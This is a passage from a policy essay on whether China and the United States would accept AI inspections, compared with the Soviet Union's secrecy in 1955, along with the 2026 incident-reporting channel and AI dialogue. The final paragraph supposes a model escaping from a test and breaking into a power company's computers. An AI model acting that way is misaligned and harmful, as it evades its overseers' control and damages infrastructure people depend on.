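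American leaders sometimes speak as if a lead in AI could be decisive. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins." But China also wants to win, and its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A state that is behind but expects to overtake its rival has less reason to welcome monitoring than the likely laggard Daley describes.

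The leader also has more to lose from theft. By Raschka's measure, an inspector who copied the weights of the best American model would save China about three months if the model was already public, and more if it was not. Stealing each new model would keep the gap closed. An inspector who copied Kimi K3.1 Pro would give the United States nothing, since Moonshot has already published it. Inspectors could learn training methods on both sides, and a Chinese company that had learned to manage with fewer chips would want to protect its methods as much as an American company would.

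American officials already worry about Chinese spying on the AI industry. *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), by two analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research center, discusses allegations that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative targeted the chief executive of Nvidia. China denies the allegations. Nvidia's board ordered an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets. The paper stresses that the allegations do not prove that any technology changed hands. Still, it would be hard to persuade the Senate to admit Chinese inspectors to American laboratories while such allegations were in the news. In 2001, the United States rejected inspections of its biological laboratories, partly to protect its secrets.

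### 1955 and AI compared

| | Soviet Union, 1955 | China, 2026 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of secret | Where its bombers were and how few it had | Chip stocks, supply routes, training methods, military uses | Weights of the best models, training methods, unreleased models |
| How long it stays useful | Years for the location of a base, perhaps days for the position of a bomber | Years for a building, months for a chip count, until discovery for a supply route | Months for a model's weights, possibly longer for a method |
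| Who already knows it | Hardly anyone outside the country | Outsiders can estimate large sites and test published models, but know much less about supply routes and military work | Outsiders can use the released models, but do not have the weights |
| What a rival could do with it | Destroy the bombers on the ground | Tighten export controls or sabotage important sites | Copy the models and close the gap |

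The most important difference is how a rival could use what it learned from inspection. A successful attack on Soviet airfields could have decided a nuclear war in a day, and the Soviet Union could not have undone the damage. If the United States discovered a Chinese supply route, China would lose chips but could look for another route. Chinese leaders therefore have less to fear from inspection than Khrushchev did, as long as AI does not decide wars. If they came to believe that AI would decide wars, losing a large data center would seem to them much more like losing the Soviet bomber fleet.

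Chip counts also go out of date. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, so an inspector's count from 2026 would be a poor guide two years later. This helps the inspected state, but inspectors would have to keep coming back, and each visit would be another chance to learn something besides the number of chips.

Commercial satellites have weakened one of the Soviet reasons for secrecy. In 1955 only a government with spy planes could hope to photograph a Soviet bomber base. Now a private research group has estimated Horinger's capacity from satellite pictures it bought. China cannot keep its largest sites secret by refusing inspectors, so a refusal would mainly hide what goes on inside them.

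If the comparison with the Soviet Union holds, China would probably resist inspections that traced its chips to their suppliers or examined its training data, especially if Americans carried them out. It might accept a count of chips or a declaration of large training runs if it received chips or equally good information in return. The United States would probably resist any inspection that brought Chinese officials near its model weights. These are guesses, since neither government has yet had to decide whether to accept such inspections.

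### What the two governments have said

American and Chinese officials have talked much more about warning each other of accidents than about inspection. On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other about AI incidents that threatened national security. Lonergan reports that Bessent said it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" with each other.

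President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and prefers "super intelligence" for all AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Apart from the name, the two announcements closely matched.

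The Chinese account of the meeting between Xi and Trump also said that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control. A promise to keep AI under human control reveals nothing about China's capabilities, and China has similarly preferred to discuss intentions in nuclear matters. But the United States has made such promises too, as when President Joe Biden agreed with Xi in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

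Lonergan notes that the September arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification and do not restrain either country's work on AI. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation. China could therefore welcome them without deciding whether to admit inspectors. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). This shows that Beijing wants to talk, as the Soviet government did in 1955.

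Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This fits Daley's argument that a leader may not want limits, although Trump was not responding to an inspection proposal. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. They could do this by describing their methods, without letting each other examine a model.

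Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported in July that former American officials expected the US-China AI talks to give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. An American government group had hoped for similar insight into the Soviet Union from the 1958 talks on surprise attack. Chinese officials can read such remarks and may become more careful about what they say.

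Outside experts have gone further than the governments. American and Chinese specialists whose discussions help inform official talks have proposed nuclear-style safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They worry that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman thinks restraint makes sense for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too, which would require some form of verification. In a joint paper, Shih and colleagues present lessons from past cooperation as a starting point for that work, but they do not speak for their governments.

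Even the incident channel could force a government to reveal something it would rather hide. Suppose a Chinese model escaped from a test and broke into a power company's computers. A prompt warning might keep the United States from mistaking the break-in for an attack, but it would also reveal that China had a model capable of it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government using the channel can at least choose which incidents to report and how much to say, which would be much harder with foreign inspectors on site.
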